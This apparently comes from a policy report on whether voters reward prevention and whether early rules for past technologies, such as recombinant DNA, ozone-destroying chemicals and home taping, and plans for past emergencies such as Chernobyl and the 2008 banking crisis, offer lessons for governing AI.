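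This can turn voters against useful spending. In an invented example, 20 of 100 politicians are corrupt and always fund prevention. The other 80 are honest and fund it only when they face a high risk, which a quarter of them do. So 20 corrupt politicians and 20 honest ones spend. A voter who sees a politician spend should raise their estimate of the chance that the politician is corrupt from 20% to 50%, while a politician who spends nothing must be honest. An honest leader who has seen an alarming risk assessment therefore has a reason not to fund prevention, to avoid looking corrupt.

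This problem could affect spending on AI preparation more than spending on flood preparation. Voters can see a levee and ask whether the river has flooded before, but few could judge whether a model-testing agency needs a larger budget, or whether a licensing rule would protect the public or the established companies.

Hartmann tested voters' doubts about prevention in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Interviewers described a flood and asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates for parliament, varying at random what each had done about prevention and relief and how well it had worked. People gave more credit for relief efforts than for prevention efforts, but when they learned that prevention had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Each person made six choices, and there was some evidence that people who repeatedly saw prevention succeed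 became more willing to reward it.

This supports the idea that people doubt prevention more than they dislike it, but Hartmann found no evidence that corruption caused the doubt. His experiment did not fully test Gailmard and Patty's model, because participants were told how corrupt each candidate was. The experiment also depended on repetition. Voters who face floods every rainy season can learn that a channel works, but they are unlikely to get several chances to learn whether preparing for transformative AI works.

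Jacobs and Matthews found another kind of doubt in the United States. Their 2008 conference paper, *Does Timing Matter?*, described a survey experiment on a hypothetical reform of Social Security pensions with immediate costs and later benefits. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2012) reported that people gave less weight to delayed benefits, but found little evidence that impatience was the reason. Much of the effect came from people's doubts that the policy would have the predicted results so far ahead and that future politicians would keep the commitment. Jacobs and Matthews wrote on the political science website Good Authority that voters "don't trust politicians' promise of long-term policy benefits".

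If that is right, the design of a policy can change its popularity. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) reports three further survey experiments in which support for public investment depended on who had authority over it and what rules they had to follow. Support was higher when those arrangements made the promise credible. A government that wanted public backing for an AI safety fund might therefore do better to protect the money from being diverted later than to describe the danger more vividly.

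Impatience may still matter somewhat. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that more patient people were more willing to invest in preparedness. This is a correlation, so it does not directly contradict the Social Security experiment. Living through a disaster was not associated with greater support for preparedness, whether they used people's own reports or county records. Telling people more about the cost and effectiveness of prevention changed support in the expected direction among both Democrats and Republicans.

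### What people say they want

Public support for prevention looks stronger in surveys that ask about it directly. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that scholars mistook a lack of electoral reward for a lack of public support. In 2021, they explained the difference between prevention and relief to 2,932 American adults, then asked which the government should put first for natural and public health disasters. Of these respondents, 69% chose prevention, 20% chose relief and 11% chose neither. In a second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when the Covid-19 pandemic was less prominent, the share choosing prevention was about five percentage points lower.

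Strong majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The questionnaire doesn't seem to have created this preference. Before seeing any mention of prevention or relief, respondents wrote down what came to mind about spending on disasters, and 30% brought up prevention while 33% brought up relief. Prevention also kept more support than relief after people had read arguments on both sides.

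Gilens and colleagues then described a governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or declined to do so. They did the same for relief. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Healy and Malhotra found the reverse in real elections, and the difference is probably due to what the respondents knew. Gilens and colleagues told them what the governor had spent, which few real voters would know. The respondents had also just read nine arguments for prevention, including the estimate that $1 spent on it saves $15, and ten for relief.

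A survey company recruited people to match national quotas rather than sampling the population at random. The researchers removed those who answered too quickly or failed attention checks, then weighted the rest. Quotas and weighting can correct for age or education, but not for every way in which people who join survey panels differ from those who don't.

Gilens and colleagues checked whether people mean what they tell pollsters by looking for state ballot measures on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 9 of the 11 (82%) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of all such referendums in a similar period. With so few cases, the difference amounts to about one measure. The list also includes two measures that pay at least partly for relief, a Missouri reserve fund for emergencies and a Louisiana amendment that released savings for the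 costs of declared disasters. Still, voters approved large sums for dams, levees and flood control, so they can support prevention even when asked to approve specific spending.

A recent disaster did not guarantee success. In 1994, after the Northridge earthquake, Californians rejected $2 billion in bonds for relief and prevention.

Voters decide on a single policy in a referendum, but in an election for office, prevention competes with the economy, party loyalty and everything else a candidate represents. People can want prevention and vote for it in a referendum, yet never think of it when choosing a president. *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, a news article from Georgia Tech, where Short works, therefore went further than the evidence when it presented the referendums as proof that Americans vote for candidates who favour prevention.

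### What legislators think voters want

Politicians may underestimate public support for prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. The legislators also gave more weight to constituents' support for relief. When told what their state spent on relief and prevention, members of the public thought on average that it should spend about six times as much on each.

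Gilens and colleagues also describe a Canadian study by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in which local politicians who thought voters looked beyond the short term were more supportive of long-term investment themselves. The belief may encourage the support, or politicians who already favour long-term investment may prefer to think that voters agree.

The surveys show that many people favour prevention, but the American and French election results give no sign that voters reward it. Legislators can therefore misjudge what voters want and still be right about how they vote. Correcting that mistake would remove only part of their reason to wait. They would also need a way to make sure voters heard about their preventive work.

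News coverage may increase officials' support for preparation. In an experiment by Mullin and Hansen (2022), local officials became more willing to support repairs that needed a substantial tax increase after learning that a newspaper had reported on an infrastructure failure that caused flooding.

### From polls on AI to votes on AI

AI policy now has a similar gap between opinion and votes. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). According to the article, the public also overwhelmingly wants the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

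A majority of that size is useful, but people who agree with "too fast" have not chosen a policy. Some could agree because they fear losing their jobs, others because they worry about their children or think superintelligence could escape human control, and they might want quite different laws. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats may struggle to convince constituents that a single piece of legislation addresses all their concerns.

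The answer also doesn't show what people would give up for preparation. Gilens and colleagues reminded people that more spending might mean higher taxes, and Bechtel and Mannino had their respondents divide a fixed budget of $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave preparedness 48%. Pollsters could ask a comparable question about AI, such as whether people would accept a year's delay to useful medical software so that inspectors could test the model behind it.

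Support for prevention can shrink as survey questions more closely resemble a voting decision. In the 2021 disaster survey, 69% put prevention before relief, but only 29% wanted "much more" spending on prevention once the question mentioned taxes. Higher prevention spending by the imaginary governor raised the share who would "definitely" vote for that governor by 9.9 percentage points. These questions measure different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a politician who treated the 69% as available votes would greatly overestimate the electoral reward for prevention.

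The same caution applies to the 64%. If one in ten of those people would change their vote over the speed of AI, that is about 6% of the public, enough to decide many elections, but if only one in a hundred would, it is 0.6%, which most candidates could ignore. The result of the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress, also doesn't show how many voters had AI in mind.

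Some preparation may not need to win votes. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward presidents for preparedness spending, but did not clearly punish them for it either. A parliament could probably expand a small AI-testing institute without gaining or losing many votes, since it would cost each taxpayer little. A rule that delayed popular products or raised their prices would be more noticeable, and its supporters would need voters who cared enough about AI to defend it.

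## Did early rules for past technologies change what happened?

Governments and scientists have sometimes restrained a technology before it did serious harm or voters asked them to. Supporters of early rules for AI cite some of these episodes as proof that foresight works, and opponents cite others as proof that it doesn't. Both kinds of episode are hard to interpret because, when a feared harm never comes, the precautions may have prevented it or the harm may never have been likely.

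### Harms that never came

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new technologies would each cause a disaster without precautions. Governments take precautions against all 1,000, and these work four times out of five. Twenty of the technologies will cause disasters and 980 won't, but the precautions will have prevented a disaster in only 80 of those 980 cases, or about 8%. An official who sees one technology cause no disaster can't tell whether it is one of the 80. The official learns very little from that outcome, because the chance that the technology was dangerous was 10% beforehand and is still about 8% afterwards.

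Well-known cases are also not a fair sample. Campaigners retell the warnings that people heeded, critics retell the rules that failed, and hardly anyone writes about a false alarm that officials ignored. Five cases therefore can't show how often early action works, but three tests help in judging each of them:

- Timing: did anyone act before serious harm had occurred?
- Behaviour: did people do something differently as a result?
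- Counterfactual: is there a credible account of what would have happened otherwise?

Rules can come early and change behaviour without protecting anyone.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA technology joins DNA from different organisms. It later allowed companies to produce human insulin in bacteria, but in the early 1970s some biologists feared that it could create new diseases. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the alarm to a telephone call in June 1971. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the controversy that followed. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack called Berg to object because he had heard that the virus's DNA might end up in *E.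 coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and put the *E. coli* experiment on hold.

In 1973, biologists learned of a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Some of them asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, and in July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Some scientists already resented the effect of caution on their research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who had warned an earlier meeting on tumour viruses that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer.

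About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to each experiment's "perceived hypothetical risk" (Congressional Research Service, 1982). On the last evening, a law professor explained who might be liable if the research hurt someone. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that this frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

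The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, and required researchers to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. They also banned a few experiments.

The scientists acted before any known harm, but they did not look far ahead. They worried about experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that the conference spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Grace found no sign of preparation for anything 15 years off, and no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technology long before it arrived.

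The early rules on recombinant DNA did change behaviour. According to Grace, everyone observed the moratorium, although no law required it. Scientists who broke the later guidelines risked losing federal money, which funded most of this research, as the ethicist LeRoy Walters explains in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation, and the NIH penalised him through his existing grants and his access to new ones. Companies did not depend on these grants, but they followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Grace found that they did so more rigorously than most universities. Walters estimates that the whole process delayed research by two or three years at most.

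The case that early rules changed the outcome is much weaker for Asilomar, because the danger turned out to be slight. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the fears there greatly overstated. Walters still thinks the caution was prudent, since nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. That is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it doesn't show that the decision prevented any harm.

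The guidelines might also have done too little if the danger had been real. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that precautions halve the chance. This would halve the harm if each escape caused a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it would only extend the expected time until that happened from one month to two. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than scientists had believed.

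Some of Asilomar's benefit did not depend on whether recombinant DNA was as dangerous as feared. Many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes, and Fredrickson describes them transferring cultures by mouth through a pipette plugged with cotton. Because of Asilomar, these researchers had to learn basic laboratory safety. Berg later counted this among the conference's most important results.

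Walters argues that the guidelines' main fault was the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, so a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm, complained that the rules were loosening too slowly. The NIH relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s, which was easier because they were grant conditions rather than regulations.

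### The Cambridge review board

The political argument continued after Asilomar. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. The best-known dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces it to Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. A newspaper put the plan on its cover in June 1976, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who regularly sought confrontations with Harvard, called hearings.

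Scientists at Asilomar had treated the risks as a matter for laboratories and their funders. Vellucci asked why a crowded city should accept them, and the city council used its public health powers to halt the research. The halt lasted three months according to Scheffler and half a year according to *A Controversy On Tape*. The council also appointed nine residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor, to a review board that questioned experts on both sides for about five months.

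In January 1977 the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board in Massachusetts recommended that recombinant DNA research go ahead under stricter conditions than the NIH's. The city council then passed an ordinance that banned experiments requiring P4 containment, the highest level, required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines, and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. David Baltimore, a biologist at MIT, complained that the ordinance kept him from doing experiments the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

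Residents also found risks that national guidelines had overlooked. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, the review board discovered that wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, well known for leaking into basements, ran near the site. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it entered the sewers. But in June 1982 a technician there poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but its president later took samples from the drains.

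The danger was slight, so the ordinance probably did little to protect anyone's health. But Scheffler argues that local rules helped the industry grow. Biogen preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already resolved whether to allow the work, while neighbouring towns might still ban it. Biogen helped revise the ordinance in 1981 and accepted inspections and fees, but resisted a full annual review of its permit. Another company, the Genetics Institute, failed to get permission in nearby Somerville and met hundreds of worried residents in Boston before it moved to Cambridge. By 2024, about 90 communities in the Boston area had passed such rules.

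Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the ordinance doesn't fully explain its choice of location. Californian companies moved to towns with looser rules, and their industry grew too. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a company planning to spend millions on a building may prefer a strict rule it knows to a local dispute that could restart at any time.

### Embryo research in Britain

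Research on human embryos raised a moral dispute about what scientists should be allowed to do, unlike recombinant DNA, which raised fears of an accident. The first baby conceived outside the body, by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Britain in 1978. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes two camps in the debate that followed. One opposed all research on embryos out of respect for human life, and the other would have permitted it for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive.

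In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Two years later it recommended that embryo researchers be required to have a licence and be barred from keeping an embryo beyond 14 days after fertilisation. Around then a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. An American government board had proposed the same limit in 1979, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* points out.

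Public opinion on embryo research took years to settle after the Warnock report, although a speaker in a House of Lords debate on AI credited Warnock with settling it, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *AI Systems* (2026). In February 1985, seven months after the report, MPs voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have banned the research. Opponents delayed the bill until it ran out of parliamentary time. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme that year, while scientists and patients campaigned for the research. In April 1990 the House of Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year made the 14-day limit law and created an authority to issue licences.

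Parliament acted before research reached the limit, but the limit changed almost nothing for about 25 years afterwards. As *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains, keeping embryos alive in the laboratory was still difficult when the American board proposed the limit, and 14 days seemed more than enough. Then in 2016 a British and an American team kept embryos alive for almost two weeks. The British team stopped because the law required it, and the American team because researchers in many countries had come to accept the limit.

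The 1985 vote makes it fairly credible that Britain might well have banned embryo research without a respectable compromise on offer. In the United States, the board that proposed the limit lapsed in 1980, Congress never made its proposal law, and for years the federal government neither paid for embryo research nor controlled what private clinics did. The limit had more effect in Britain because Parliament set up a regulator to enforce it.

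Whether this prevented harm depends on a moral judgement, because people who oppose all embryo research think the Act allowed harm. But the Act shows that a limit may be easier to agree on before scientists can reach it, with the difficulty coming once they do. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says in *Regulate to innovate* that longer embryo culture and embryo-like structures grown from stem cells are now putting the law under pressure, although Parliament has amended it.

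### Ozone

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly reacted with anything. For the same reason, CFCs could survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland based their warning on laboratory chemistry and calculation, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

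The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The government acted out of foresight, but the ban also cost little because many customers had already switched to pump sprays, roll-on deodorants or cans with other propellants. A few other countries, including Canada and Sweden, also restricted CFC sprays. World production of the main CFCs fell for some years, then rose again as other uses grew.

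In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require them to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted such a loss there. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

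Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, denied in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the ozone hole produced the agreement. He wrote that the negotiators set the hole aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. The decisive measurements, which linked it to chlorine, became public two weeks after the signing. There were also other pressures to limit CFCs. American environmentalists had sued to force their government to regulate them, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted the need for some international limit.

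Benedick's account is first-hand, but officials can be alarmed by a discovery they don't cite in negotiations. Most plausibly, foresight led to the spray-can ban and the Vienna Convention, and foresight and alarm together led to the Montreal cuts. Once the cause of the hole was clear, governments went much further and agreed in 1990 to end production of the main CFCs.

Ozone has the strongest counterfactual of the five cases because scientists understand the chemistry well enough to model it. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated an atmosphere in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980.

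This shows what the world gained by giving up CFCs, but not how much it gained by starting early. Governments would probably have acted eventually, after scientists explained the ozone hole. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so every year of delay would have added to the damage. The early work also meant that governments already had trained scientists, a framework treaty and negotiators who knew one another when the alarming news came.

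### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology works with materials a few billionths of a metre across, which can behave differently from the same substances in bulk. Around 2000, some writers feared that tiny machines might copy themselves out of control. American officials also feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops in Europe. In December 2003, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for a federal research programme. The Act required the programme to study ethical, legal and environmental concerns while the technology was developing. These concerns included the possible use of nanotechnology to create "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

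From 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two research centres on nanotechnology and society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. In one line of work, social scientists joined laboratories and regularly asked researchers why they were making particular choices. Erik Fisher, who developed the method, reported that some researchers then changed the materials they used or how they disposed of waste. These changes were small, and the laboratories that agreed to host an observer may have been unusually open to questions.

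Public rules changed less. The Act gave regulators no new power over products. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to submit safety information voluntarily, and only about 30 did. The agency did not require manufacturers to report on their nanomaterials until 2017, more than 13 years after the Act. Berkeley, California, had required disclosures since 2006. Cambridge considered a nanotechnology ordinance, but its health department advised against one in 2008.

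Toxicology research had more practical results. Animal studies showed that carbon nanotubes, tiny carbon cylinders used to strengthen materials, could damage the lungs. In 2013 the federal workplace safety institute recommended a limit on how much workers should breathe in. The same national programme had supported this research, although scientists would probably have done some of it anyway.

The United States began studying nanotechnology early, but this had only a modest effect on behaviour. Although no nanotechnology disaster followed, it is hard to say that the Act prevented one. The fear of self-copying machines remained speculative, and for the more ordinary risks, nobody has modelled what would have happened without the Act, as researchers have for ozone rules. Research on social effects can still be valuable if it trains people who can later advise a government, though a search for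 changed products would miss this benefit.

### Home taping

In the late 1980s, record companies feared digital audio tape, which let people copy music without the quality loss of older cassettes. Their threats of lawsuits kept most of the recorders out of American shops. Congress settled the dispute with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required digital recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. Manufacturers paid a royalty of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media, and record companies lost the right to sue consumers for private, non-commercial copying.

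The Act came before mass digital copying and changed the machines that companies sold. But people soon began copying music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was not a recorder under the Act because it took its files from a computer. Napster, a file-sharing service, appeared that year. American record sales then fell for more than a decade, though economists dispute how much of the fall copying caused. The harm lawmakers feared occurred more clearly here than in the other four cases, and it came through a gap in the Act.

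Winter and Bullock use the Act to argue that governments are bad at predicting technology, and contrast it with the hands-off American approach to the early internet, which they think has aged better. The Act is a fair warning about rigid definitions, but poor foresight is only part of the explanation, because Congress knew about computers and exempted them to get the law passed. The court that ruled on the Rio noted that the exemption was part of a negotiated compromise, without which the computer industry would have fought the bill.

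### What separates the cases

The cases differ in who had to comply, what restraint cost, whether people had substitutes and how clear the harm was.

| Case | Who had to comply | Cost of restraint | Substitutes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field, mostly with federal grants | A delay of two or three years at most | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | Specific but hypothetical |
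| Embryo research | Licensed laboratories in one country | Almost nothing until 2016 | Research on younger embryos | A moral objection |
| Ozone | A few large chemical producers and their customers | Low for spray cans, higher for other uses | Ready for spray cans, in development for the rest | Measurable, with one main cause |
| Nanotechnology | Companies in many industries | Very little, since the Act restricted no products | Different for each material | Different for each material |
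| Home taping | Makers of digital recorders | A copying control and a small royalty | Computers, which the Act did not cover | Lost sales, of disputed size |

Early rules worked better when there were few actors to regulate, especially when a government or funder controlled something they all needed. Biologists needed grants, and British embryo researchers needed a licence. There were also few makers of digital recorders, but regulating them achieved little once people could copy music without their machines.

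Substitutes can therefore help a rule or undermine it, so lawmakers have to ask whether a substitute prevents the harm or only gets around the rule. Manufacturers have less reason to oppose a ban on CFCs if they can fill spray cans with another propellant, but people can get around a rule for tape recorders by copying music on a computer.

Governments also acted sooner when a rule required people to give up little. American regulators banned CFCs in spray cans, where they were easy to replace, before restricting them in refrigerators. Parliament set a 14-day limit on embryo research when no researcher could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab. Clear evidence of harm mattered more for expensive measures, such as ending CFC production, than for cheap ones.

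The rules that lasted could be revised. As views of the danger changed, the NIH relaxed its guidelines and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol. Governments later extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs, because they warm the climate. Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since several usually appear together.

### How AI compares

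Grace studied Asilomar to find out whether it was a useful precedent for AI. She found several similarities, including that experts in both cases had to assess an unfamiliar risk without good data, and that some possible mistakes were too harmful to learn from. She also found two large differences. Leading biologists had organised Asilomar, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led efforts to make AI safe. The biologists were also dealing with immediate dangers, while people concerned about AI were mostly preparing for something at least 15 years away.

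Both differences have since narrowed. In 2023 several of the most eminent AI researchers and the heads of leading companies signed a statement naming extinction as a possible risk. Many forecasts now put transformative AI within 15 years.

The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today, because the field's small size helped in 1975 and competition and commercial pressure have since grown. Berg thought people lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research because it could lead to profitable products. He advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies had a stake. It is too late to follow that advice for AI, since private companies already build the most advanced systems and no public funder can discipline them by withholding a grant.

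As with CFCs, only a few companies make the most capable AI models, which makes regulation easier. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can run it outside the developer's control, much as computer owners could copy music without a tape recorder. A company that delays a model may also lose customers and its lead over rivals. Customers have no ready replacement for a general-purpose model, whereas they had one for spray cans. The harms people fear range from cyberattacks to loss of human control, and no single measurement could settle the questions about all of them the way chlorine measurements settled the cause of the ozone hole.

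The closest attempt to repeat Asilomar had little success. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017 and published a set of principles. In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer paused. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute repeated the faults of the original conference, including its reliance on a small group of experts.

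Their criticism is more relevant to the legitimacy of the process than to why the pause failed. Berg's committee had a much easier task than the Future of Life Institute, which asked competing companies to suspend a central part of their business. The committee asked academic colleagues to postpone particular experiments, and Grace notes that it kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

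In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb and prefers other precedents, including British embryo research. She told TIME that AI is too important to leave to the AI community alone. The Warnock committee supports her view, because its chair was a philosopher and Parliament gave the final decision to elected members. But days since fertilisation are easy to count, and researchers could keep to the limit without agreeing on what an embryo could do. A limit on AI would need a measure of dangerous ability that regulators could trust. AI developers might also reach that limit within months, whereas Parliament had about a quarter of a century before anyone came close to the 14-day limit.

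The home-taping problem has already appeared in AI law. Winter and Bullock point out that the EU's AI Act lets its regulator update many details, but not the rule that certain duties apply to "models". Companies often cannot tell whether a modified model counts as a new one with duties of its own. A legislature can reduce this risk by letting a regulator revise such definitions, but it would still need a substitute for the NIH's grants, such as a licence that developers need.

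## Does a plan made in advance help when an emergency comes?

Preparation is easier to judge once an emergency arrives, because researchers can compare what a government had ready with what it did. They have to assess separately the written plan, the practised ability to carry it out, and leaders' willingness to use both, because a government can have an excellent plan that nobody has rehearsed, or well-trained staff whom ministers ignore.

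### Chernobyl's two treaties

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, while fallout spread across Europe. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Early Notification Convention requires a state to warn others of an accident that could affect them. The Assistance Convention sets out how states ask for and provide emergency help.

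Governments had worked on both subjects for more than 20 years. The Nordic countries signed a mutual-aid agreement in 1963, and the IAEA circulated model agreements in 1967, as Watanabe explains in *Multilateral conventions*. Governments could not reach a worldwide agreement at the time. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they considered a binding treaty again but expected slow negotiations. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), they decided to start with advisory guidelines that negotiators could use later if a treaty became possible. The IAEA issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

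After Chernobyl, experts from 62 countries agreed on the text of both treaties in less than four weeks, from 21 July to 15 August 1986. They drew on the earlier guidelines. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the reporting guidelines "served as the basis" for the notification treaty. The preamble to the Assistance Convention, printed in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), mentions the agency's work on assistance guidelines. These sources don't show how much of the treaties' wording came from the guidelines.

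The guidelines could not settle the political disputes. Under the notification treaty, a state has to report an accident only if radioactive material is likely to cross a border and could affect another country's safety. Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on this point because the country that had the accident would make that judgement. The Swiss expert doubted that a warning on these terms would come early enough. Nuclear-armed states kept weapons accidents out of the obligation, although five of them promised to report such accidents voluntarily.

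The Soviet Union had helped draft the reporting guidelines, yet it did not report Chernobyl promptly. When journalists asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, whether the new treaty would have made a difference, he said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident. If he was right, a binding treaty might not have produced an earlier warning either.

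Other nuclear agreements prompted by the same disaster took much longer. Governments adopted a convention on nuclear safety only in 1994, although experts had long had detailed technical standards to build on. Reforming the rules on liability for nuclear damage took from 1988 to 2004. A text prepared in advance saves drafting time but does little to overcome objections to cost. Safety standards and compensation can be expensive from the start, whereas a duty to warn neighbouring countries costs a government almost nothing until it has an accident.

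### The financial crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could break the deadlock on AI governance, and the banking crisis of 2007–08 is one of the three cases they draw on. Chatham House credits the fast response to that crisis mainly to institutions that already existed. Central banks and finance ministries provided emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. The G20, until then a forum for finance ministers, became the place where heads of government coordinated their policies. The Financial Stability Forum, a small body founded after the Asian financial crisis of the 1990s, became the Financial Stability Board, with a wider membership and more responsibilities.

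Existing law also affected what officials could do in 2008. Since 1932 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had been able to lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances". It used this power in March 2008 to support the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns, and in September to rescue the insurer AIG. Regulators could also take over a failing high-street bank and keep it running while they sold it, but they had no such power over large investment banks until Congress created it in 2010. They therefore couldn't take over Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy in September 2008 turned a serious crisis into a global panic. Economists still dispute whether the Federal Reserve could have lent Lehman enough to survive.

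The US Treasury also had a plan. In April 2008 two officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo called "Break the Glass" on how the government might rescue the banking system. They mainly proposed buying up to $500 billion of the banks' bad assets, but they also considered other options, including buying shares in the banks. In September the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy assets. Congress agreed in early October, and within two weeks the Treasury had decided to buy shares first, because this would strengthen the banks faster. The government did not use the officials' preferred option, but the months they had spent comparing options still helped.

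Chatham House adds that the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, which gave them a shared reason to cooperate, and that officials understood how financial panic spreads. The second point overstates their understanding, since regulators knew the theory but spent much of 2008 trying to find out which banks held the losses. The institutions that responded quickly had also failed to prevent the crisis, and poorer countries had little influence on the rules that followed.

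One of those rules resembles what some people propose for AI. Regulators now score the largest banks on their importance to the world's financial system, and a bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Scoring above the threshold is a trigger, an observable condition agreed in advance that brings a specified power or rule into effect.

### WannaCry

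On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers and demanding payment to unlock them. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 34% of the trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS). The attack exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed in an update released two months earlier.

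The National Cyber Security Centre, which the British government had set up the year before, coordinated the response with private security firms. Chatham House argues that the centre's technical credibility gave it authority even though it was new, and that informal contacts between experts helped them share information quickly. But luck also mattered. Marcus Hutchins, a young security researcher outside government, noticed that the program was trying to reach an unregistered web address. No plan had assigned him the job, but he registered the address, which stopped most of the spread within hours.

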